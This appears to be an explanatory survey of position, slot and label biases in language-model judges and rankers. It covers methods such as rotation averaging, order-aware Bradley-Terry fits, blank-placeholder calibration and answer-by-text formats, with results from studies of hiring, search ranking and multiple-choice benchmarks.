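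Li and Ding then simulated two of these judges choosing the best of six items. Using Williams squares instead of random shuffles raised the success rate of the judge modelled on Claude by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points, but made no detectable difference to the one modelled on Gemini. The squares require no extra resources, so they are worth using on short lists even for gains this small.

Rotations can also miss an effect of order entirely, because a question that gets the same answer under every rotation may get a different one under some other order. Ok and colleagues therefore treat the flip rate over the rotations as a lower bound on the flip rate over all orders.

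### AnyJev with two options and with twenty

Zhang and colleagues ran AnyJev on eleven open models and three tasks, with 300 questions per task. The two-option task was to decide whether a text was a prompt injection, an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model. The other two tasks were to sort bank customers' queries and to sort newsgroup posts, each into twenty categories. They measured the flip rate by reversing the list.

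| Task | Options | Flip rate, one order | Flip rate, averaged | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2 | 18.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 73.3% |
| Bank queries | 20 | 32.8% | 13.8% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 33.4% | 18.3% | 60.9% | 66.8% |

(The first row covers only eight models. Zhang and colleagues left out the other three because they put too little of their probability on the answer labels.)

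The zero doesn't test the additive model, because it would occur whatever form the bias takes. With two options, the rotations of a list are the list and its reverse, so someone who starts from the reversed list sends the same two prompts and averages the same two answers.

The tasks with twenty options can test whether the bias depends only on the option and its slot, because reversing the list produces twenty new orders. An additive bias would leave the averaged answer unchanged, but the answer changed for 14% and 18% of the questions. An interaction between option and slot can't explain those changes either, because the reversed list also puts every option in every slot once, so each option would keep the same leftover bias after averaging. The model's score for an option must therefore depend partly on how the other options are arranged around it.

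Individual models differ widely from the average figures. SmolLM2-1.7B, one of the smallest, changed 87% of its answers on the bank queries before averaging and 26% afterwards. Qwen3-30B-A3B changed 14% before and 10% afterwards. Without SmolLM2, the mean for that task falls from 27% to 13%.

Averaging raised accuracy for all eleven models on both long lists. Zhang and colleagues also scored each rotation separately for four combinations of model and task, and averaging scored 0.3 to 2.3 points below the best rotation and 3.5 to 9.3 points above the worst. Nobody knows in advance which rotation is best, so avoiding the worst ones is still useful. Averaging takes twenty runs per question, although Zhang and colleagues also give a rule for stopping early.

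Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them. Every caller would then send the same set of prompts, so the flip rate would be zero by construction, but B would still follow A in nineteen of the twenty prompts. They did not measure the effect of sorting.

They did try to stop the options from influencing one another by blocking the model from reading one option while it processed another. But the model needs to see the alternatives to choose among them, and on a question with 18 options, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 4%, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 63% for the rotation average.

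### Estimating the slot effect instead

The recruiter can also leave the orders uneven and estimate the slot bonus from the results. The usual model for pairs is Bradley-Terry (1952), which gives each candidate i a strength s_i and sets the log-odds that i beats j to s_i − s_j. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver added a term for order, which *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) compares to home advantage in sport or playing white in chess.

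Cai and colleagues apply it to language models. In DIAL, the log-odds that a judge prefers i to j are s_i − s_j + b when i comes first and s_i − s_j − b when i comes second, where b is that judge's own slot effect. If a pair appears in both orders, half the sum of the two log-odds gives the difference in strength, and half their difference gives the slot effect. For X and Y, these are (2.0 − 1.0) / 2 = 0.5 and (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5, which match the values the example started with.

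For a single pair, fitting the model gives the same result as averaging the log-odds. The fit is more useful when the recruiter has only choices without log-odds, or has many pairs whose two orders were not used equally often. X and Y may tie over two votes, but the fit also uses X's results against every other candidate. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a fit of this kind over average win rates, with further terms for a judge's bias toward particular models and toward long answers.

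Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 language models, showing each pair in both orders. They then kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons for five order-sensitive judges. A fit that pooled the judges and ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes. DIAL's predictions stayed about as accurate, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position.

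Some analysts average the two orders first and then fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. *Who can we trust?* (2026) explains why raw probabilities need some such treatment. The probabilities that X beats Y and that Y beats X should add up to 1, but when each is listed first in its own prompt, they are 0.881 and 0.731, which add up to 1.612. Averaging makes them add up to 1, but it also shrinks the gap, as it did for X, so the gap in the fitted model is too small as well.

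This matters most when several judges vote. Some ranking methods estimate each judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its choices respond to differences in quality, and give insensitive judges less weight. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that averaging the orders makes a judge with a strong slot bias look insensitive. For close contests, its estimated sensitivity is multiplied by about 1 − D², where D is the share of the time it picks the first of two equally good answers minus the share it picks the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its estimated sensitivity falls to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

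For 15 real judges, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the shrinkage predicted by the formula and the shrinkage they measured. Llama-4-Scout kept 54% of its sensitivity after averaging. On the MT-Bench data, a fit with no slot term ranked Claude-v1 above GPT-4. Adding the term put GPT-4 first, as human votes did.

### When strength and slot are inseparable

If a comparison always shows the same candidate in the same slot, no statistical model can separate the candidate's quality from the effect of the slot. Suppose a company always lists its current chatbot first and a challenger second, and the current one wins 73% of the time, which is 1.0 in log-odds. The current one may be better by 1.0 with no slot effect, the two may be equally good with a slot effect of 1.0 favouring the first slot, or the challenger may be better by 0.5 with a slot effect of 1.5.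 All three explanations predict 73%, so even another million comparisons in the same order would not distinguish them.

Adding candidates doesn't help if some always come first and the rest always come second. Raising the strength of every first-listed candidate by 1 and lowering the slot effect by 1 leaves all the predictions unchanged.

Showing even one pair in both orders is enough to separate the slot effect from the candidates' strengths, provided a chain of comparisons links all the candidates. Cai and colleagues prove that the two can sometimes be separated even when no pair is shown in both orders. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C and A with C, always in alphabetical order, and the log-odds for the first-listed candidate are 1.9, 1.7 and 2.1. Adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels the strengths and leaves one slot effect, 1.9 + 1.7 − 2.1 = 1.5.

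That calculation relies heavily on strengths adding up from one pair to the next. Chawla and colleagues found language models with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With such a judge, some of the circularity would end up in the estimate of the slot effect. Showing each pair in both orders is safer because the slot effect is then estimated from the same two candidates.

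Changing the order of answers can't separate some biases from an answer's strength. For example, a judge's preference for wordy answers remains because an answer is equally wordy in every slot. Xu and colleagues proved that ordinary comparisons can't distinguish a good answer from a wordy one that the judge overrates. They measured how much evidence the comparisons gave for separating quality from wordiness, and found none in any of 48 datasets, even with 26 times as many comparisons. They found such evidence only when they showed the judges the same content in a short and a wordy version.

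## What do blank placeholders reveal about a model's slot preference?

Averaging over slots and fitting a slot term both estimate slot bias from comparisons between real candidates. A recruiter can also measure it without candidates by keeping the question, slots and labels, putting the same blank placeholder in every slot, and reading the probability the model gives each label. With three placeholders, a model with no slot or label bias would give A, B and C a third each. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 would show a preference that doesn't come from the applicants.

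The placeholder can be an empty string, "N/A", or one real record copied into every slot. As with real candidates, separating the model's preference for a slot from its preference for a letter takes several prompts with the letters in different orders. The probe can't show how a strong candidate affects the next one on the list, because all the records are the same.

Blank placeholders are attractive because a blank prompt adds only one request, while rotating twenty candidates takes twenty requests per question. But this saving relies on the assumption that the preference a model shows among blanks carries over unchanged to real candidates.

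### A film review that reads "N/A"

The method was first used in classification. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 label film reviews as positive or negative. Their prompt gave one example of each, followed by the review to be labelled. When they replaced that review with "N/A", GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by the probability the model gave that answer on the blank. Suppose the model gives a real review 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative". Dividing gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected answer is "Negative". A review now counts as positive only if the model's original probability for "Positive" is above 61.8%.

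With no examples in the prompt, correcting for the bias measured with a blank placeholder raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics from 43.9% to 73.9%. However, the bias depends on the whole prompt. Changing the examples, their order or the wording changes the model's answer to the placeholder "N/A", so each template needs its own blank run.

The choice of blank also affected accuracy. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the blank and 79.4% with "the man." Random keystrokes did about as well as "the man." Zhao and colleagues ended up averaging the results from three blanks.

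They blanked the item to be classified, so they measured a preference between the words "Positive" and "Negative". Others have blanked different parts of the prompt. Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, removed the context and kept the answer choices to measure how probable each answer was regardless of the question. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) leaves the facts of the case blank and counts how often the decision stays the same. A blank probe measures the influence of whatever remains in the prompt, so measuring slot bias requires blanking the candidates.

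### Subtracting the blank

Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Emptiness*, did this for search engines. A first search produces a numbered list of documents, and a language model then puts them in order of relevance by writing out their numbers, best first. Their method, CapCal, works as follows:

1. Send the real prompt and record the probability that each document's number comes next.
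2. Send the prompt again with the same query and numbers, but with "This is a placeholder" instead of each document.
3. For each number, find how far its blank probability is above or below an equal share, and subtract a multiple of that from its real probability.
4. Choose the next document by these corrected scores, and repeat with the documents that are left.

(A number can take more than one token, so CapCal multiplies the probabilities of its digits and of the bracket that closes it. Otherwise "1" would collect some of the probability that belongs to "10".)

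For a candidate among n that remain, the corrected score is

S = P(real) − α × (P(blank) − 1/n),

where α sets the strength of the correction. Here is an invented example with three applicants and α = 1. The last column uses the older method, dividing by the blank probability and rescaling the results to sum to one.

| Slot | Blank | Real | Corrected by subtraction | Corrected by division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
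| First | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The correction put the second applicant ahead of the first. The first applicant's lead had been so small that any α above 0.15 would have changed the winner.

The right correction depends on the form of the bias. Division is exact if each slot adds a fixed bonus to the log-odds, as in the additive model. Blank candidates all have the same content score, so their probabilities are proportional to e raised to the slot bonus. A real candidate's probability is proportional to e raised to the content score plus the slot bonus. Dividing it by the blank's probability in the same slot cancels the bonus and leaves only the effect of content. Subtraction with α = 1 is exact if each slot adds a fixed amount to the probability itself.

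The two methods differ most for weak candidates. If a weak third applicant had a real probability of 0.01, subtraction would still add the 0.13 by which the third slot fell short of 1/3, giving a score of 0.14. Division would only multiply the 0.01 by the same factor as any other probability in that slot.

CapCal reduces this problem by setting α to a constant β times the entropy of the real prediction. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when one candidate has all the probability and highest when all candidates share it equally. The probabilities 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13 have an entropy of 0.99, while 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 have an entropy of 0.38. With β = 1, the second prediction gets a correction less than half as strong as the first, which lowers its top candidate from 0.90 to 0.84, compared with 0.83 under division.

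Lv and colleagues chose this rule because they expect a model to rely on position when the content leaves it unsure. A fixed bonus in log-odds also changes the probabilities less when the model strongly favours one option. Division therefore makes a smaller correction in those cases without any weight, and the entropy weight partly reproduces this effect for subtraction.

### Ten search benchmarks

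Lv and colleagues tested CapCal on ten benchmarks, five of general web search and five from specialised fields such as finance and nutrition. The score, NDCG@10, rewards a ranking for putting relevant documents near the top, and is given here out of 100. They also ran a method that shuffles the documents ten times and combines the ten rankings. These are the averages over the ten benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
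|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 39.8 | 53.7 |
| Ten shuffled passes | 42.2 | 55.2 |
| CapCal | 45.3 | 55.2 |

With one extra prompt, CapCal matched the results of ten shuffled passes on the larger model and beat them on the smaller one. It also raised the average of a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 52.8 to 53.9.

CapCal raised the score in 28 of 30 cases across the three models and ten benchmarks. The two exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B's scores on web search benchmarks, which fell from 71.1 to 69.9 on DL19 and from 51.5 to 50.2 on DL20. Most of the gains were modest. The paper claims improvements of more than ten points for the smallest model, but its main table shows only one, from 11.0 to 24.5 on ArguAna, a collection of arguments.

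Search results complicate tests of a correction for slot bias. The first search has already put the documents it rated most relevant at the top, so a model that favours early slots will often be right by accident. When the researchers shuffled the documents first, the smallest model's uncorrected score on DL23, another web benchmark, fell from 54.6 to 43.6. CapCal's average gain on the five web benchmarks rose from 5.1 points to 7.2, because favouring early slots no longer helped the uncorrected model. The original order might also explain the two losses, though nobody repeated the shuffling test with Qwen2.5-7B.

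The starting order also complicates the comparison with ten shuffled passes, because shuffling discards the search engine's ranking and CapCal keeps it. Any early-slot bias left after the subtraction then favours the documents the search engine ranked highest, which helps CapCal. With shuffled documents, CapCal averaged 53.1 on the five web benchmarks using the small model, against 53.8 for the ten passes. Its lead therefore seems to come partly from the search engine's ranking, though 53.1 is still a good result for so much less computing.

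Subtracting the slot preference does little for a model that has already lost most of its bias. RankZephyr learned to rank from lists in many different orders, and CapCal lowered its score on four of the five web benchmarks, by at most 1.2 points. But a Qwen3-0.6B model that the researchers trained for ranking in the same way still improved on all five with CapCal.

### Does it matter what the blank contains?

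If a blank prompt revealed a pure preference for slots, the kind of blank would make no difference. Lv and colleagues tried eight kinds on the smallest model. Here are five of them on two of the web benchmarks:

| Text in every slot | DL19 | DL23 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| "This is a placeholder" | 54.5 | 57.6 |
| The first document, copied | 56.1 | 53.0 |
| A single space | 55.8 | 50.5 |
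| Spaces, as long as the first document | 58.4 | 53.7 |
| Random text, as long as the first document | 50.2 | 49.3 |

Every kind of blank beat the uncorrected model on four of the five web benchmarks, but on DL23 six of the eight lowered the score. The researchers' conclusion that the correction works whatever the placeholder's wording therefore holds only for the other four. The default sentence did best on DL23. The gap between the best and worst blanks was about eight points on both benchmarks in the table, larger than most of CapCal's gains. Someone who adopts the method should test several blanks on questions with known answers rather than assume that an empty string is the most neutral.

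*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where using "N/A" as the placeholder greatly reduced accuracy. The task, QNLI, asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so a blank prompt has "N/A" in both places. The two texts then match, and PaLM 2-S, a Google model, leaned towards saying yes. Correcting for that supposed bias cut its accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%, while using random words instead of "N/A" cut it to 65.6%. The same "N/A" correction raised the larger PaLM 2-L's accuracy on the task from 64.7% to 69.7%, so one can't simply keep a list of safe placeholders.

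A recruiting model may treat twenty blank files as a fault in the data and give most of its probability to the start of a reply that reports the problem. A, B and C would then share the small remainder, perhaps 2%, and their shares might have little to do with how the model chooses between real applicants. The recruiter should therefore record the labels' total probability before she rescales them.

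### Twelve identical options

The most direct test of the central assumption is to measure a model's slot preference on blanks and on real questions and check whether they agree. Khan and L (2026) did this in *Maya a1* with Laya, the open decision model from the earlier example about rich and poor people. Laya places a marker in front of each option, computes a score at each marker, and turns the scores into probabilities, rather than returning letters.

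On 951 questions with three, five or twelve options, reordering changed Laya's answer 25.8% of the time. (They used every rotation for the shorter lists and six random orders for the twelve-option ones.) Khan and L then trained three copies of Laya on the same 2,818 examples:

- One copy saw the options in a new random order on every pass through the data, and its flip rate fell to 7.2%.
- Another saw them in a fixed order. Its flip rate fell to 11.4%, so most of the improvement came from the examples themselves.
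- The third used shuffled options and a "parallel" layout. Its flip rate was 0.5%.

Flip rates across repeat training runs were 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and 8.6% to 13.8% without. The ranges overlap, and the benefit of shuffling is fairly small.

The parallel layout numbers the words of every option from the same starting point and blocks attention between options. When Zhang and colleagues blocked this attention in ordinary models, accuracy collapsed on a long list. Laya kept an accuracy of 86.0%, almost the same as the shuffled copy's 86.3%, because Khan and L trained Laya for the new layout and a later stage still compares the options.

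The blank probe gave all the options the same description and assigned their letters to slots at random. An equal share among twelve options would be 8.3%, but the original Laya gave its most favoured slot 18% and its least favoured 4%. To measure the effect on real questions, a separate test used 270 questions about support tickets, each with the same twelve topics in 24 random orders, and compared accuracy across the different positions of the right answer.

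| Version of Laya | Favourite slot ÷ least favoured, identical options | Accuracy gap between best and worst slots, real questions | Flip rate over 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 | 10.1 points | 35.2% |
| Trained, fixed order | 1.4 | 4.5 points | 13.0% |
| Trained, shuffled | 2.2 | 1.4 points | 10.7% |
| Trained, parallel layout | 1.2 | 0.0 points | 0.0% |

The blank probe ranks the worst and best versions correctly but swaps the middle two. The shuffled copy has a stronger slot preference than the fixed-order copy when the options are identical. On real questions, however, the shuffled copy's slot gap is no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.57), while the fixed-order copy's gap is well beyond chance. Subtracting the shuffled copy's blank preference from its real answers would therefore introduce a bias.

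The ratio on identical options can also be misleading for shorter lists. With five options, it was 1.4 for the original and 1.5 for the shuffled copy, which suggests no improvement, but the flip rate on real five-option questions about hardware failures fell from 33.0% to 4.3%.

Khan and L conclude that shuffled training removed most of the flips on realistic questions but left a slot preference that appears when the content is uninformative. This is plausible because every training question had a right answer, so training did little to teach the model to treat twelve identical options equally. They leave open whether the remaining preference decides ambiguous cases. If it does, the result on blank placeholders should matter most to a recruiter when two applicants are nearly equal.

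Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, report the same probe in another form. Mohammed Nayeem Khan of Intel led both studies, and the figures appear to come from the same runs, so they are not independent confirmation. With twelve options, the original Laya gave its favourite slot 2.17 times an equal share, the shuffled copy gave its favourite 1.54 times and the fixed-order copy 1.19 times. With three or five options, no version gave any slot more than 1.31 times an equal share. The probe used 120 unrelated texts, and Khan and colleagues give no margin of error, so the difference between the two trained copies could be partly noise. They count the original's result as inconclusive against their own limit of twice an equal share.

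*Rigel-Ladon* also tested whether a single slot preference applies to every kind of real question. The shuffled copy's accuracy showed no trend from the first slot to the last on the support-ticket topics it had trained on. On twelve-option questions about which personnel department should handle a request, which it had not trained on, accuracy fell by 7.6 points from first to last. The original Laya also showed a clear drop, of 6.4 points, only on the personnel questions. The researchers looked for these trends after their planned test had mostly found nothing, so the results need repeating. If they hold up, a model's slot preference depends on the questions, and one blank reading can't represent it for both sets.

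### Using real lists instead of blank ones

Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the bias from ordinary inputs, without knowing the right answers. Their method, batch calibration, averages the model's scores for each answer over a batch of real examples and subtracts that average from each prediction. It worked well with about ten examples. On QNLI, where "N/A" had cut PaLM 2-S to 56.9%, batch calibration brought it to 82.5%. Over 13 tasks the same model averaged 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with "N/A" and 74.4% with batch calibration.

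The correction was for answer words, where a model's average over a batch can be misleading. If 80% of the reviews in a batch are positive, an unbiased model's average will also lean positive, and the correction will adjust for that lean as if it were bias.

This difficulty doesn't arise for slots if the recruiter puts the applicants in random order. In the long run, every slot then gets equally good applicants, so a lasting difference between slots must come from the language model. She should average the log probabilities for each slot. In the additive model, everything except the bonuses evens out over many random lists, so the differences between the slot averages are the differences between the bonuses. With twenty slots, she would probably need far more than ten lists, because in a small batch some slots will get stronger applicants by chance.

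This estimate still assumes that one set of slot bonuses fits all her lists. But it comes from real applicants for the job she is filling, so she doesn't have to guess how the model reacts to an empty file. She can also use both methods. If the blank reading differs from the average over real lists, she has reason not to subtract the blank reading.

Correcting for a preference may not improve accuracy even when the preference is estimated from real inputs. Khan and colleagues divided each option's probability by the average that its name received over the unlabelled test questions. Accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Zhang and colleagues' AnyJev can also divide out a preference for certain labels, but on a test set of 46,320 decisions, its best accuracy came from the rotations alone. These corrections were for names or labels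 rather than slots, but a slot correction should also be checked on held-out questions.

All these corrections need the model's probabilities, and Lv and colleagues say that CapCal can't work with a service that returns only text. The recruiter could estimate the probabilities by repeating both the blank prompt and the real one many times, but for a short list, running the rotations would take fewer calls.

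## Can labels and stand-in names tilt the choice?

A recruiter who wants to keep an applicant's sex out of the decision can replace each name with a neutral one, such as "Candidate A". The model then identifies its choice by that stand-in name, and it may be biased towards one stand-in over another.

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, encountered this while testing 22 language models for gender bias. Language models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions, with no names or hints of sex. For each job description, Rozado drew two CVs from the same profession, put a man's name on one and a woman's name on the other, and asked each model which applicant was better qualified. Rozado then repeated the question in a new conversation with the names swapped. Of 30,800 requests, 30,690 produced a usable answer.

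The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women by a statistically significant margin. Better CVs can't explain this, because every CV carried a woman's name once and a man's name once.

Rozado then replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's with "Candidate B". The models chose A 52.3% of the time. Twelve models significantly preferred A and two preferred B. Counted by sex, these results would suggest that hiding the names had turned a preference for women into a slight preference for men, even though the prompts no longer contained anything about sex.

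In the next experiment, the men were Candidate A only half the time, and every model chose men and women equally often. If a model picks A 52.3% of the time whoever A is, men win 52.3% of their contests as A and 47.7% as B, which averages 50%. The preference for A is as strong as before, but it now helps both sexes equally.

Rozado calls this last experiment a sanity check, which is about right. Even a model that always answered A would have produced parity between the groups, just as it would have produced the 50% that Brucks and Toubia reported. Parity also doesn't help an applicant whom the recruiter enters only once, as Candidate B.

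### Which effect was largest?

The stand-in name had a small effect compared with the order of the applicants. When Rozado reanalysed the first experiment by order, the models had chosen the first-listed applicant 63.5% of the time. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favoured the first applicant, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second. Being listed first raised the log-odds of being chosen by 0.55, having a woman's name by 0.28 and being called Candidate A by 0.09.

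These are averages over models available by May 2025, when Rozado first posted the study, so the exact sizes may not hold for newer models. Other studies give some support to the finding that slot had a larger effect than sex. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that slot effects in hiring and other choices were mostly stronger than gender effects. In the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a follow-up to the hiring study, most models again tended to prefer the first-listed candidate when being chosen was good for the candidate.

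*Fragile Preferences* also found a strong bias towards certain names. A name can therefore tilt the choice as a label does, apart from anything it suggests about sex. If a study always compared the same man's name with the same woman's name, a model's preference for that one woman's name could look like a preference for women in general. Rozado drew from 110 men's and 110 women's first names, which makes this error unlikely.

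### Did the swap balance the slots as well?

Each of Rozado's pairs has two names, two CVs and two slots, and the second prompt can rearrange them in three ways.

| Change in the second prompt | Each name gets both slots | Each name gets both CVs | Each CV gets both slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names swap, CVs stay in place | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each name moves with its CV | Yes | No | Yes |
| CVs swap, names stay in place | No | Yes | Yes |

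Two prompts can balance any two of these pairings, but balancing all three takes four prompts, one for each combination of CV order and name assignment.

Rozado describes the first experiment as swapping the names between the same two CVs, and the Candidate A experiment as swapping the candidates' positions "as in Experiment 1". These descriptions are consistent if the CVs stayed in place, because moving a name from the first CV to the second also moves it to the second position. In that case, the swap balanced the names across positions, and a preference for the first position doesn't explain the preference for women.

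The totals rule out the worst case, in which one gender was always listed first. Women were chosen 56.9% of the time and first-listed applicants 63.5% of the time, and these shares would be equal if women had always come first. If men had always come first, they would have been chosen 63.5% of the time, but women were chosen more often than men.

If the CVs did stay in place, the same CV came first in both prompts, so when it wins under both names, one can't tell whether it was better or just first. This hardly matters for the 63.5% figure, provided the program chose at random which CV to put first. Over 700 pairs, a model that judged only the CVs would pick the first-listed one about half the time, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, and the observed figure is 13.5 points above half. The order matters a great deal for a recruiter with one real pair of applicants, who should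 run all four prompts.

### Moving the label without the slot

Reordering the candidates can't separate label bias from position bias if the first one is always labelled A. On an exam about teaching, *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn. Some models avoided D, but the paper acknowledges that this method can't show whether they were avoiding the letter or the last position.

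To separate the effect of position from the effect of the label, the recruiter also has to print the labels in both orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being better than Y adds 0.2 to applicant X's log-odds of being chosen, coming first adds 0.7, and having the label A adds 0.3.

| First in the prompt | Second in the prompt | Log-odds for X |
|---|---|---|
| X, labelled A | Y, labelled B | 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
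| X, labelled B | Y, labelled A | 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Y, labelled A | X, labelled B | 0.2 − 0.7 − 0.3 = −0.8 |
| Y, labelled B | X, labelled A | 0.2 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.2 |

The usual swap, with A always on top, uses only the first and third prompts. The average of their results is 0.2, the true difference between the applicants. Half the gap between their results is 1.0, the sum of the slot and label effects. The recruiter can pick the right applicant from these two prompts, but she can't tell how much of the 1.0 comes from the slot and how much from the label.

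If X is called A in both slots, as the men were in Rozado's experiment, the recruiter is running the first and fourth prompts. Their average is 0.5, because it counts the effect of the letter A as part of X's merit.

All four prompts together separate the three effects. The average of the four results gives the difference in content. For the label effect, she adds the two results in which X is A, subtracts the two in which X is B, and divides by four: (1.2 − 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.3. The same calculation with first and second place gives the slot effect of 0.7.

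This assumes that the effects add up, but a list labelled B, A may itself confuse a model. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the option letters in their 2023 study of multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. Labels with no obvious order, such as K and T, avoid the problem.

### Letters or places?

Wang and colleagues, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, had attributed the effect of order to position. Zheng and colleagues attributed it mainly to the letters, because GPT-3.5's bias persisted when the letters were shuffled but almost disappeared when they were removed. Other kinds of label didn't reliably reduce the bias. On MMLU, the standard deviation of the hit rate across options was 5.5 points with A to D, 3.8 with the numbers 1 to 4, and 8.1 with letters in brackets. Telling the model that the options were in random order didn't help either, with a standard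 deviation of 6.1.

Their correction, PriDe, estimates how much a model favours each letter from a small set of real questions. The model answers each of these questions under every rotation, and PriDe averages the logarithms of the probabilities by letter. Here is an invented question with three options, X, Y and Z:

| Options, top to bottom | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
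| Y, Z, X | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Average of the logarithms, rescaled | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

Each letter has been paired with each option once, so the effect of the options' content cancels out and the last row shows the model's bias toward each letter. PriDe then divides the probabilities on the remaining questions by this row, as contextual calibration divides by the probabilities from a blank prompt. AnyJev instead averages the same kind of table by option, which cancels the effect of the letters and leaves that of the content.

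PriDe needs few extra requests. If 5% of four-option questions go through all four rotations and the rest go through once, the average is 1.15 requests per question, compared with 4 when every question is rotated. Across 20 models, the estimated preference was stable whether it came from 2% or 20% of the questions. An estimate from one subject also worked on others, although accuracy could drop slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two.

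PriDe's success doesn't show whether letters or positions matter more, though. A is always the first option in its prompts, so the estimated preference for A includes any preference for the first position. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it an advantage that the method doesn't need to separate the two.

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) challenged the evidence from shuffled letters. They repeated the shuffle on 11 open models, but the change in bias varied too much between models to rule out an effect of position. They then replaced the letters with two sets of symbols that have no natural order, one common ($, &, # and @) and one rare (including a section sign and a Cyrillic letter). Accuracy fell for every model and most became more biased, whereas the bias should have shrunk if the familiar letters A to D were its only cause.

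In a last test with the rare symbols, Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled either the symbols alone or the option texts alone. Bias rose in some models and fell in others, with no clear pattern. The researchers concluded that both biases are hard to remove and acknowledged that they couldn't measure how much each contributes.

Some of the unpredictability may be noise. The last test used three subjects with about 300 questions in total, or roughly 75 for each symbol. A hit rate of 40% on 75 questions has a standard error of almost six percentage points, which is as large as many of the biases in question. The result gives good reason to doubt that letters explain everything, but only weak evidence for any other explanation.

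### Seeing a letter and answering with one

Removing the letters changes both the prompt and the way the model has to answer. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had to write out the whole option. Its bias might have fallen because it no longer saw the letters or because it no longer had to answer with one.

Alzahrani and colleagues happened to test the second possibility. They kept the letters in the prompt and compared choosing the most probable letter with choosing the option whose full text was most probable, after adjusting for length. With identical prompts, bias was lower using the full text on both MMLU and a set of school science questions, though accuracy was usually somewhat lower too.

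Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, varied the labels and the form of the answer separately. They wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random-word options, and picked one option at random as correct, so a model can't beat 25% by reasoning about the questions. Each prompt opened with five solved examples, and the researchers put the right answer in the same position in the examples and the test question. A model could then score well by copying the pattern, and with ordinary letters as labels, several of the 13 open models scored above 95%.

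| Labels in the prompt | Form of the answer | Average scores of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Letter | All at 40% or above |
| Identical dashes | Letter | Lower for some, still high for several |
| Letters | Full text | Six close to 25% |
| Identical dashes | Full text | Eight at 25% |

Changing the form of the answer helped more than changing the labels, and making both changes helped most. Even with both, Llama-3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B stayed well above 25%. The test measures how readily a model copies a pattern from the examples, not whether it has a built-in preference for A. When the correct answers kept their original random positions, every model scored about 25%, even with letter labels. Still, the result agrees with the 2024 comparison and suggests that the change in how the model answered accounts for much of Zheng and colleagues' most striking result, the near disappearance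 of bias in GPT-3.5.

### Dashes in place of letters

Nowak and colleagues turned the last row of that table into a method for ordinary exams:

1. Print a dash in front of every option.
2. Tell the model to finish with "the answer is", followed by the option word for word.
3. Turn the model's answer and each option into lists of numbers with a small text-similarity model.
4. Count the option whose numbers are closest to the answer's as the model's choice.

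The last two steps allow for small changes in wording. The procedure needs one request per question and no access to probabilities, and it took about 3% longer than asking for a letter.

The researchers tested it on five real benchmarks, measuring how much a model's accuracy varied as they moved the right answer around. On average, the variance fell to a third of its value with letters, so the typical spread in accuracy fell by about 40%. On common-sense questions the variance fell to 0.11 of its value with letters, but there was almost no average gain on MMLU-Pro (0.99), which has the longest lists, with ten options per question. Llama-3.1 and one of the Qwen3 models gained almost nothing overall.

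Part of the improvement came from breaking the pattern in the examples, which the researchers had arranged to be as misleading as possible. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, they left the examples alone, and the variance fell by about half. That result is probably the better guide to ordinary use. The researchers also measured whether models gave the same answer in every order. Models were often more consistent with letters than with the dashes, which Nowak and colleagues attribute to consistent copying from the examples. On GPQA, 10 of the 13 models were more consistent with the dashes.

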